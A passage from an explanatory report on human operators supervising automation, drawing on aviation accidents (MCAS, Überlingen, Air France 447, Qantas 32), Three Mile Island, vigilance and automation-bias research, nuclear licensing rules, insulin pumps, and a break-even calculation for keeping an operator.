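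Comparing three sensors does not help if two fail in the same way. In 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze during the climb, and the computers rejected the one that was still working. The aircraft lost about 1,200 metres before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. To end the false nose-down command, they had to switch off part of the air data system, which removed the protection altogether. An override switch of the kind Rogers wanted would have been quicker.

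Boeing's MCAS had a much weaker safeguard against bad data. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack they add lift that makes the control column lighter to pull. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. During development Boeing raised the tail's maximum movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. If a pilot countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, it could activate again five seconds later, and it could keep doing so as long as the sensor showed a high angle. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was active. The pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

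On 29 October 2018 a miscalibrated sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards. Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they used two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim and reached their destination.

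On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, who knew about these switches, used them about half a minute after MCAS first activated. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back with the hand wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS moved the tail again, and the aircraft hit the ground less than 30 seconds later.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later learned that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator. Kahn and colleagues recount that the NTSB found the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from those Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment.

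The revised version, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train in a simulator for a failure.

Auto GCAS saves pilots and the original MCAS killed them, even though the 5-g pull of Auto GCAS is far more violent than anything MCAS commanded, so the amount of authority does not explain the difference. One explanation is timing. Auto GCAS takes over when the pilot has no time left to act, so even an imperfect manoeuvre is better than none, whereas MCAS acted on healthy aircraft that pilots were flying competently. The systems also differ in what happens when the data are wrong. Auto GCAS checks its data and stays inactive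 when they are doubtful, its manoeuvre ends within seconds, and the pilot can cancel it without knowing why it started. To stop MCAS for good, pilots first had to work out what was happening while several other warnings sounded and the aircraft was already diving.

### When a computer and a controller disagree

Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance computer, TCAS, which issues instructions to the pilots but in its basic form does not move the controls. When two aircraft are on a collision course, their computers coordinate opposite manoeuvres by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Doing the opposite of an instruction is more dangerous than doing nothing, because it sends both aircraft in the same direction.

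On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two screens while technicians had part of the warning system out of service, noticed the danger late. He told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS and also descended. All 71 people on both aircraft died.

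The controller could not see the TCAS commands, and the Tupolev's crew did not know that the other aircraft had received the matching command. International procedures and the airline's manuals gave incomplete and partly contradictory advice on whether TCAS or the controller took priority. A similar conflict over Japan in 2001 had ended in a near miss with about 100 injuries.

In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it contradicts a controller, and that a controller who hears that a crew is following one must not try to change the aircraft's path. Engineers also improved the software so that it reverses its orders more reliably when one aircraft moves the wrong way. Airbus has since added an autopilot mode, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that can fly the avoidance manoeuvre while the pilots watch.

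The new rule gives TCAS priority because it has more recent data than the controller and has access to the instructions given to the other aircraft, while a controller needs several seconds to speak and be understood. The rule applies only in this kind of emergency, and the controller's instructions stand for the rest of the flight. Pilots may still refuse a TCAS order that would endanger the aircraft.

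### An automatic landing with two conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland takes control of a small aircraft for much longer than any of these systems. A pilot or passenger can start it with a red button, and it can start by itself when the cabin loses pressure or the pilot appears incapacitated. It then chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, terrain and runway, flies there, announces its intentions by radio and lands. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that the system was first certified in 2020 and that more than 1,700 aircraft are equipped with it. A pilot can switch it off at any point. According to Sweeney and Ali's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), it does not work if the aircraft has mechanical trouble, no fuel or jammed controls.

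Autoland was first used in an emergency from activation to landing on 20 December 2025. A King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 7,000 metres. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. They left it on. According to the aircraft's operator, they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. They watched the system and were ready to take over, so they were on the loop by choice. The King Air landed safely near Denver.

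The operator supplied the account of the pilots' reasoning, and a single landing is weak evidence of reliability. But the landing exposed a weakness in the design. Autoland sent air traffic control a false message that the pilot was incapacitated, and early news reports repeated it. The operator described the system as all-or-nothing, meaning the pilots could not correct the message and keep the automatic descent and landing.

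## The operator as monitor and backup

While Autoland flew the King Air down to Denver, its pilots only had to watch and be ready to take over. Airline crews and power-station operators spend much of their working time in this role, and drivers of partly automated cars have it too. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, and most of their experiments suggest that people do it badly, even though it looks easier than controlling the machine by hand. The experiments also suggest that people do better than the best-known summaries imply.

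### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this role, describes designers of industrial plants who consider operators unreliable and try to remove them. The designers' own errors then become a major source of trouble. The designers also can't automate everything, so operators are left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, often with little help in doing them. In practice, operators watch the automation and take over when it fails.

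Monitoring an automated plant does not maintain the skills an operator needs to take over. An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few well-timed changes, and the process settles quickly. A beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. Yet the operator has to take over only when something has gone wrong, which usually requires more skill than normal running.

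Operators' knowledge fades too. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had gained their experience under manual control, and that their successors would never gain it. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. In manual plants they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving, but an operator who must take over from the automation at once has no time for this.

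Alarms can handle part of the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. If the computer uses more factors than a person can, and works faster, the operator can't follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did in 1985.

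Much of this is argument, supported by small studies and anecdotes. At one plant, for example, operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. Experimenters have since tested several parts of the argument separately.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British airmen who searched the Bay of Biscay for submarines by radar missed more and more of them as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his laboratory test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and the watcher had to report occasional double steps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review, reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10 per cent after half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments confirmed the pattern and found that at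 least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

Bainbridge overstated this research in concluding that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour, since a 10 per cent fall leaves most of the performance intact. The decline also depends on the task. When 48 men watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, those with 16 targets on the screen became slower to respond, but those with four or eight did not.

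Some of the decline may not be a failure of attention at all. Watchers can miss a signal because they no longer perceive it clearly, or because they have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these causes. A watcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a fault only when

likelihood of this impression if there is a fault / likelihood if there is none > (1 − p)/p

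where p is the proportion of looks at the display that contain a fault. Suppose that impressions vary by chance in a bell curve and that a fault shifts their average by three standard deviations. If half the looks contain a fault, the ideal watcher catches 93 per cent of them. If one look in a hundred does, the same watcher with the same eyesight catches only 49 per cent, because most of the faint impressions are now false. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline in experiments often reflects this kind of growing caution. Real losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks, for instance with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

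The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times worse, the ideal watcher of rare faults again catches 93 per cent of them, but also raises a false alarm on nearly 7 per cent of looks when nothing is wrong. Employers who punish false alarms therefore cause operators to miss more faults.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied people who, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had automation to rely on. The 24 participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel, while software monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. For one group, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, either 14 or nine throughout. For the other group, it alternated between these two rates.

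The participants with software whose performance varied soon caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with consistent software did much worse, and it made no difference whether they had the better or the poorer version. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still did worse than the other. People apparently stopped checking the software when its performance was consistent, even if it was consistently mediocre.

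Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same effect after about 20 minutes. In another version, watching the gauges was the participants' only task, and they detected the failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's pattern of reliability. So "complacency", the usual name for this effect, is misleading, because people with other work to do may be using limited attention sensibly when they look less often at the part that seems to take care of itself.

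### Losing track of the machine

An operator who notices a failure still has to understand the situation. Psychologists call this situation awareness and often measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator what was happening. In one experiment, participants did a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules. After the program failed, participants with poor awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness participants lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

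One analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of them reported the size of their effects, so the analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A positive value means that the measure rose with more automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
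| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus improved performance in routine work but worsened it after a failure. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only gathers and interprets information with automation that also selects an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. This result has become an argument for leaving people some part in choosing actions. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 correlation rests on little data.

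Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts. The results may not carry over to real workplaces since, as Jamieson and Skraaning argue, complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not only in degree.

Short sessions also distort the failure rate. In the gauge experiment, even the better software missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a serious autopilot failure. Real operators therefore have far more time to lose the habit of checking. But they also have more training than students, work in teams and have their lives or jobs at stake. Simulators can show that an effect exists and roughly what causes it, but not how often it causes accidents.

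### Which flying skills fade

Experiments in 1971 showed that four months without practice did little harm to well-learned hand-eye skills in instrument flying but considerable harm to mental skills, such as remembering the next step of a procedure. Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, therefore tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator.

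The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off, yet as a group they followed the programmed route without either and made few serious errors.

Then the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, something none of them ever practised. They remembered how to tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the approach if they could not see the runway, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Only one pilot made no significant error.

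The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures. When they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, every pilot said that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, and only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

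While the pilots flew, an experimenter asked every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had wandered from the flight in 20 per cent of cases with the autopilot on, and in 7 per cent when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. The study had 16 pilots and no earlier test of the same people, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that some were less attentive or less able from the start.

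### Air France 447

Five years before that paper, an Air France crew faced the same airspeed problem over the Atlantic. On the night of 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at about 10,700 metres on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
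|---|---|
| 0 s | The airspeed readings become unreliable, the autopilot disconnects and the computers drop the stall protection. One co-pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 46 s | After a steep climb towards 11,600 metres, the stall warning begins to sound continuously. The co-pilot keeps pulling back. |
| About 1 min 35 s | The captain returns. The aircraft has stalled and is falling at about 50 metres per second. |
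| Seconds later | The measured speed is now so low that the computers reject it, and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2 min 15 s | The co-pilot briefly lowers the nose. The speed reading becomes valid again, and the stall warning restarts. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose still up. All 228 people aboard die. |

The pilots needed to do little at first. The aircraft was flying normally, and the standard response to unreliable airspeed was to hold a known nose angle and engine thrust. The airspeed readings were correct again within about a minute. The co-pilots noticed the problem immediately, so poor vigilance does not explain the accident. They struggled to understand the problem, like the operators Bainbridge describes, who take over without recent practice or a picture of the situation. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling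 or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude.

The cockpit's design made the stall harder to recognize. The stall warning stopped as the stall deepened and returned when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, so he could easily have thought that lowering it was a mistake. The cockpit also had no angle-of-attack display, which would have shown the stall directly. Loss of skill is therefore only part of the explanation, and more hand flying in ordinary conditions might not have helped.

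### Taking over a car

Drivers have less time to take over than pilots, and most have no special training. Researchers usually put a volunteer in a simulated automated car, occupy them with a game or a video, issue a takeover request and measure the time until they steer or brake. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019. The average takeover time was a little under 3 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over faster in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request was a sound or a vibration. Looking at a screen or holding a phone slowed them down.

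An average takeover time is not a fixed human limit, because volunteers who have plenty of time use it, and they know that a request is coming. The first movement of the wheel is also a poor measure of control. Schwarz cites data in which drivers took about 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it fully. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 460 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40. Designers also have to allow for the slowest drivers, because a time budget based on the average is too short for about half of all drivers.

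With partial automation, the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, so a takeover should in theory need no preparation. In their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed results from earlier studies. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some found that partial automation left drivers' workload at an unsuitable level, while others found workload similar to manual driving. This disagreement makes it risky to assume that a driver with hands on the wheel is ready to act.

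### Automation bias

Automation can also mislead people while it appears to be working. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without checking them enough. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, as US Patriot missile crews did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

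To measure the bias, experimenters plant cases in which the system is silent or wrong and compare the results with those of people who do the same task unaided:

automation bias = error rate with the system − error rate without it, on the cases the system gets wrong

Suppose doctors reading X-rays alone miss 10 of 100 faint tumours, while doctors using software that fails to mark these tumours miss 25. The extra 15 are omission errors due to the software. Without the unaided group, all 25 would look like automation bias. The test of the 747 pilots had no unaided group for the instrument failures, so the pilots' errors could reflect either reliance on the missing alerts or weak diagnostic skills.

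A system can cause this bias and still be worth using. If the same software helps doctors find 50 tumours they would otherwise have missed, the benefit outweighs the harm from the bias. That harm matters more when the system's errors are rare but catastrophic.

Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in experts as well as beginners, mainly when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention.

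Organisations can show the bias too. Kahn and colleagues describe how the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. Officials preferred to believe that hundreds of people were stealing rather than that the software was faulty. Unlike a missile crew, though, these officials had time, documents and repeated complaints to go on, and a researcher on the scandal blames management more than technology.

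### What helps

To keep skills from fading, Casner and colleagues recommend some flying without the flight director, but their results better support practising navigation and diagnosis. Steering by hand while a computer displays the correct path exercises neither. Practice also has to be varied. The pilots who said that their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better in the three failures than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few faults. Operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Another irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience on the job.

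Another proposal, adaptive automation, shifts tasks back and forth between person and machine as the workload changes. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple form in which people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for the next ten, and then took it back. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, and taking it back caused no lasting harm. However, the benefit shrank with practice, and ten minutes is too short for skills to fade. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that automation can harm overall performance if it does not actually reduce the operator's workload. Each handover can also confuse the operator, who must always know which tasks the computer is doing and how.

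The gauge experiment is not a reason to make software fail more often to keep people alert. Operators would stop trusting it, and checking everything can take more work than the software saves. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Attention monitoring is meant to detect when an operator has stopped watching, as the safety driver had in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Cameras can detect eyes that are off the road, and sensors can detect hands that are off the wheel. The evidence that alerts solve the problem is thin. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent warnings and suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. US regulators opened an investigation into the update four months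 later, and Kahn and colleagues considered its effect unclear. Cameras also can't detect the wandering thoughts that the 747 pilots reported. Factory managers who made operators log instrument readings had a similar problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Better displays can directly help operators understand the automation by showing target values next to actual ones, showing how much correction the automation is applying to hold a value steady, and making failures obvious. The 18 pooled experiments showed no clear benefit from the type of display, but they were too few to rule one out. Users sometimes have to create a useful display themselves. *The ironies of human factors* retells a study of heart surgery in which the operating-room staff relabelled and rearranged a new monitor before every operation until it showed blood pressure in a form they could follow.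 The monitor depended on this work, which its designers had not anticipated.

Well-designed automation can leave its operators aware and effective. Of the 11 pooled experiments that measured situation awareness, four found no effect of more automation and two found an improvement. One of these, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had 30 people carry out a simulated control task. They were more aware of the situation when the computer selected among the options, but recovered less well from failures if it had also been carrying out the actions. Pilots in another study planned further ahead during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think.

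More automation therefore does not always make operators worse, but designers still have to test whether trained crews can cope with a particular failure using the real displays. The time available to respond matters as much as the display. Bainbridge proposed manual shutdown only for processes that can run unattended for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the control system must respond automatically. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

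## What operators know that the automation does not

Operators may be poor at watching for rare faults, but they can deal with faults that nobody planned for, and they know things that no sensor reports. The safety case for keeping them rests mainly on these abilities. A pilot can look out of the window, ask a colleague or doubt an alarm that makes no sense, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a missile warning in 1983. It is much harder to establish how many accidents operators prevent this way, and whether they prevent more than they cause.

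### Why rescues go uncounted

*A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001) cites studies that implicate human error in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. Advocates of automation often use this figure to argue for removing the human. *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) gives the example of Uber, whose 2016 plan for flying taxis called for full autonomy as quickly as possible.

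The percentage of accidents attributed to pilot error can't show by itself that removing pilots would make flying safer. It rises when mechanical failures become rarer, even if pilots make no more mistakes than before. It also combines crews who crashed a healthy aircraft with crews who failed to save a damaged one, although removing the pilots would have prevented only the first kind of accident. And it leaves out the faults that crews handled before landing normally, because those flights produce no accident report.

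PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, manufacturers, airlines and pilots, looked for such rescues in ordinary flying. It drew on audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and note what the crew has to deal with. The observers recorded a malfunction as a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60 per cent. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had first entered it in the flight management computer.

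Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the major incidents the group reviewed, but in only 15 per cent of the accidents. This pattern is what one would expect if crews usually cope with broken equipment. It does not prove that they do, because the group treated these incidents as cases that crews had rescued, and the standard for noting a minor fault is lower for an observer than the standard for naming a cause is for an investigator.

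In one of the group's examples, from 2005, the computers of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the manuals had no specific instructions for the upset that followed. Pilots and airlines feared that failures without a checklist were becoming more common, because manufacturers can't test every combination of faults in closely connected electronics. Pilots also compensate for known weaknesses. For instance, crews have to check the holding patterns stored in navigation databases because some are wrong. Regulators sometimes accept less precise or less dependable equipment because they assume a pilot will catch its errors. An airliner without pilots would therefore need better equipment in places where nobody now thinks of the pilot as a safety device.

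Holbrook turned the group's 20 per cent into an estimate for the world's jets:

| Step | Number, 2007–2016 |
|---|---|
| Departures | 244 million |
| Accidents | 388 |
| Accidents involving human error, at 80 per cent | 310 |
| Flights on which pilots managed a malfunction, at 20 per cent | 48.8 million |

Dividing the last number by the one above it gives about 157,000 managed malfunctions for every accident involving human error. Holbrook calls the calculation a thought experiment, and it rests on generous assumptions. It applies a rate from a sample of observed flights to every airline in the world and, more importantly, counts interventions rather than averted accidents. Most of the 48.8 million malfunctions would probably not have destroyed the aircraft even if the crew had done nothing.

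Researchers can look for real rescues in flight recordings. Holbrook's team used a machine-learning program on 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet, to find the conditions that usually came before this event. They then looked for flights with the same warning signs that had not ended up too fast. On one of them, the pilot had exchanged height for speed early and so could still slow the aircraft later by adding drag. The recordings don't show why the pilot did this, and the team concluded that it needed more information about the circumstances. The team also surveyed air traffic controllers in airport towers, and 92 per cent said they adapted to some difficulty at least once a day. Such answers are weaker evidence than recordings because people may overrate their own contribution.

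### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traced the burst to a badly machined oil pipe. Fragments tore through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires, including some that served as backups for others. Designers have to plan for a burst disc, but the damage went beyond what the regulators' model predicted.

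The aircraft's monitoring system displayed a long series of failure messages, most with a procedure to follow. The crew decided to circle near the airport while they worked through them, which took about 50 minutes. The autopilot still worked, and the captain left it on for most of that time.

| Question | What the automation provided | What people added |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the damage? | Messages about individual systems | A pilot went to look at the wing from the cabin, and a passenger who was also a pilot showed him the fuel leak on the tail camera |
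| Should fuel be moved between tanks? | Several messages about fuel faults | The crew decided against further transfers because they did not know which parts of the fuel system were intact |
| Can the aircraft still manoeuvre? | Warnings about lost functions | The captain tested the controls by hand before the approach and again as the flaps and landing gear came out |
| Is the runway long enough? | "No result" from the landing program | The crew corrected the input and got an answer |
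| Are the engines off after landing? | Engine switches in the off position | The fire commander saw that one engine was still running |

The crew could hardly have guessed why the landing program failed. They had first entered the maximum permitted landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier. For weights up to that maximum, the program added a safety allowance for each failed system, and with nine failures the required distance exceeded the 4,000-metre runway. For heavier weights it added the allowance only once, so entering the aircraft's actual weight gave a shorter distance, with 100 metres to spare.

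The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Fuel was leaking near hot brakes, and the crew could not shut down one engine. They judged that stairs on the undamaged side were safer than the emergency slides, and nobody was hurt.

The aircraft's designers deserve much of the credit for the safe landing, but the automation installed in 2010 would not have completed the flight alone. Airbus later calculated that full braking would have stopped the aircraft with 1,700 metres of runway left. Pilots who reproduced the flight in a simulator, using real flight computers, found that the aircraft had enough working systems to continue safely. But people flew those simulated landings too. On the real approach the autopilot disconnected twice, the second time at a height of about 240 metres, and the captain landed by hand.

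The cockpit also held five pilots instead of the usual two or three, because two senior captains were there for a check flight. The ATSB thought a normal crew would probably have responded in much the same way, though perhaps more slowly. Cabin staff called the cockpit on the emergency line to report the damage, but even with five pilots there, the crew mistook the horn signalling the call for another system alarm and cancelled it.

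### Three Mile Island

Operators can also use their judgement to override automation that is working. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

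After about two minutes, low pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which began forcing about 3,800 litres of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure. In normal operation, a rising level meant the system was filling up, and their training had taught them never to let it fill completely. But water was escaping through the valve above the tank while steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more water into the tank. No instrument showed the water level around the fuel.

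Less than five minutes into the accident, the operators switched off one emergency pump and throttled the other. The top of the core later boiled dry, and about half of the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been minor if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

Neither the operators nor the automation had the true position of the valve. The pumps could run without it because they responded to low pressure whatever its cause, but the operators were acting on an explanation of what they saw, and that explanation was wrong. The error lasted until a supervisor who had just come in, and had a fresh view, suspected the valve and had the line behind it closed.

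Lessons from an incident 18 months earlier could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve had stuck and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the leak after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, wasn't damaged. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

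### Thirty minutes without an operator

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for safety systems to start automatically after any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The systems must then cope without human help for that long, so the tanks, for example, must already hold enough cooling water. Operators may start further safety functions but should not be able to negate a correct safety action. With such a design, the crew at Three Mile Island could have added cooling but could not have throttled it.

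Western European and British nuclear regulators require a plant to handle a fault without operator action for 30 minutes. This gives operators time to understand the fault, which is the slowest step in most time budgets. The Western European regulators count from the start of the fault, while Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) counts from when the operator receives an indication. If the indication comes ten minutes after the fault, the plant must run without operator action for 30 minutes under the European rule and 40 under the British rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. It also requires designers to examine how an operator could make an accident worse by misdiagnosing it.

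ONR allows exceptions if a designer can justify relying on earlier action, and it does not apply the rule to severe accidents, in which the planned defences have already failed. The word "correct" is also a problem, because a lock that keeps operators from cancelling a correct action may keep them from cancelling a false one too, as the Qantas A330 captain found when his stick at first had no effect. Reactor designers can accept this risk more easily than aircraft designers because an unnecessary shutdown usually costs money but does not kill people.

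Some new reactors may need no operator action in an accident. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a licensing rule, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that the rule creates a class of plants whose designers have shown that the plant can limit the effects of accidents without human action. Operators at these plants can work under a general licence, whereas older rules require an individual licence for each operator.

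Another proposal, NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), covers very small reactors that companies might build in large numbers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists support for autonomous operation among the proposal's features. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), the NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. A remote operator makes sense only for a reactor that can reach a safe state on its own, because the communication link may fail in the same storm or earthquake that damages the plant.

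### Insulin pumps and the missing measurement

An operator can also be necessary when nothing has failed. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear an insulin pump and a glucose sensor, and a program adjusts the dose every few minutes. This control loop works well overnight, but at mealtimes most systems still rely on the user to report the food, usually by entering grams of carbohydrate.

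Automated insulin pumps work better when users announce meals, because the sensor and the insulin both lag. Food can begin to raise blood glucose within minutes. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, which trails the blood by some five to ten minutes, and insulin infused under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect. A program that waits for the reading to rise therefore responds late. If it compensates with a larger dose, the surplus keeps working for hours and can cause a dangerous low, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. A user who announces a meal 15 minutes before eating gives the program information that the sensor might not provide for another half-hour. Engineers call this feedforward control, because the controller responds to a disturbance before it affects the measurement.

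Fully automatic systems don't use meal announcements. They have to detect a meal from the rising sensor reading, so they respond later than systems in which the user announces meals in advance.

The benefit of removing the user's task thus depends on how reliably the user performs it. Someone who announces every meal accurately gives the program earlier notice than the sensor can. Someone who often forgets loses less when the task is removed, and a wrong entry can do harm because the pump then delivers insulin for food the user never ate.

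Some designs also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so the program can correct its own overdoses. This lets it respond more strongly to a rising reading, even without a warning from the user. When a machine lacks an operator's knowledge, designers can sometimes compensate by making its mistakes reversible.

### The break-even condition

A simple calculation shows why an operator can be essential to one machine and a hazard to another. Suppose that automation meets a situation it can't handle L times per hour, and that each of these situations ends in an accident unless the operator steps in. The operator succeeds with probability r, but also causes m accidents per hour that would not otherwise have happened. Then

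accident rate without an operator = L

accident rate with an operator = L·(1 − r) + m

The second rate is lower only if

L·r > m

This is the break-even condition. On the left are the accidents that the operator prevents, and on the right those that the operator causes. Two invented cases give opposite answers:

| | Less reliable automation | More reliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| L, per hour | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
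| r | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| m, per hour | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Accidents per million hours without an operator | 100 | 1 |
| Accidents per million hours with an operator | 21 | 1.5 |
| Safer choice | Keep the operator | Remove the operator |

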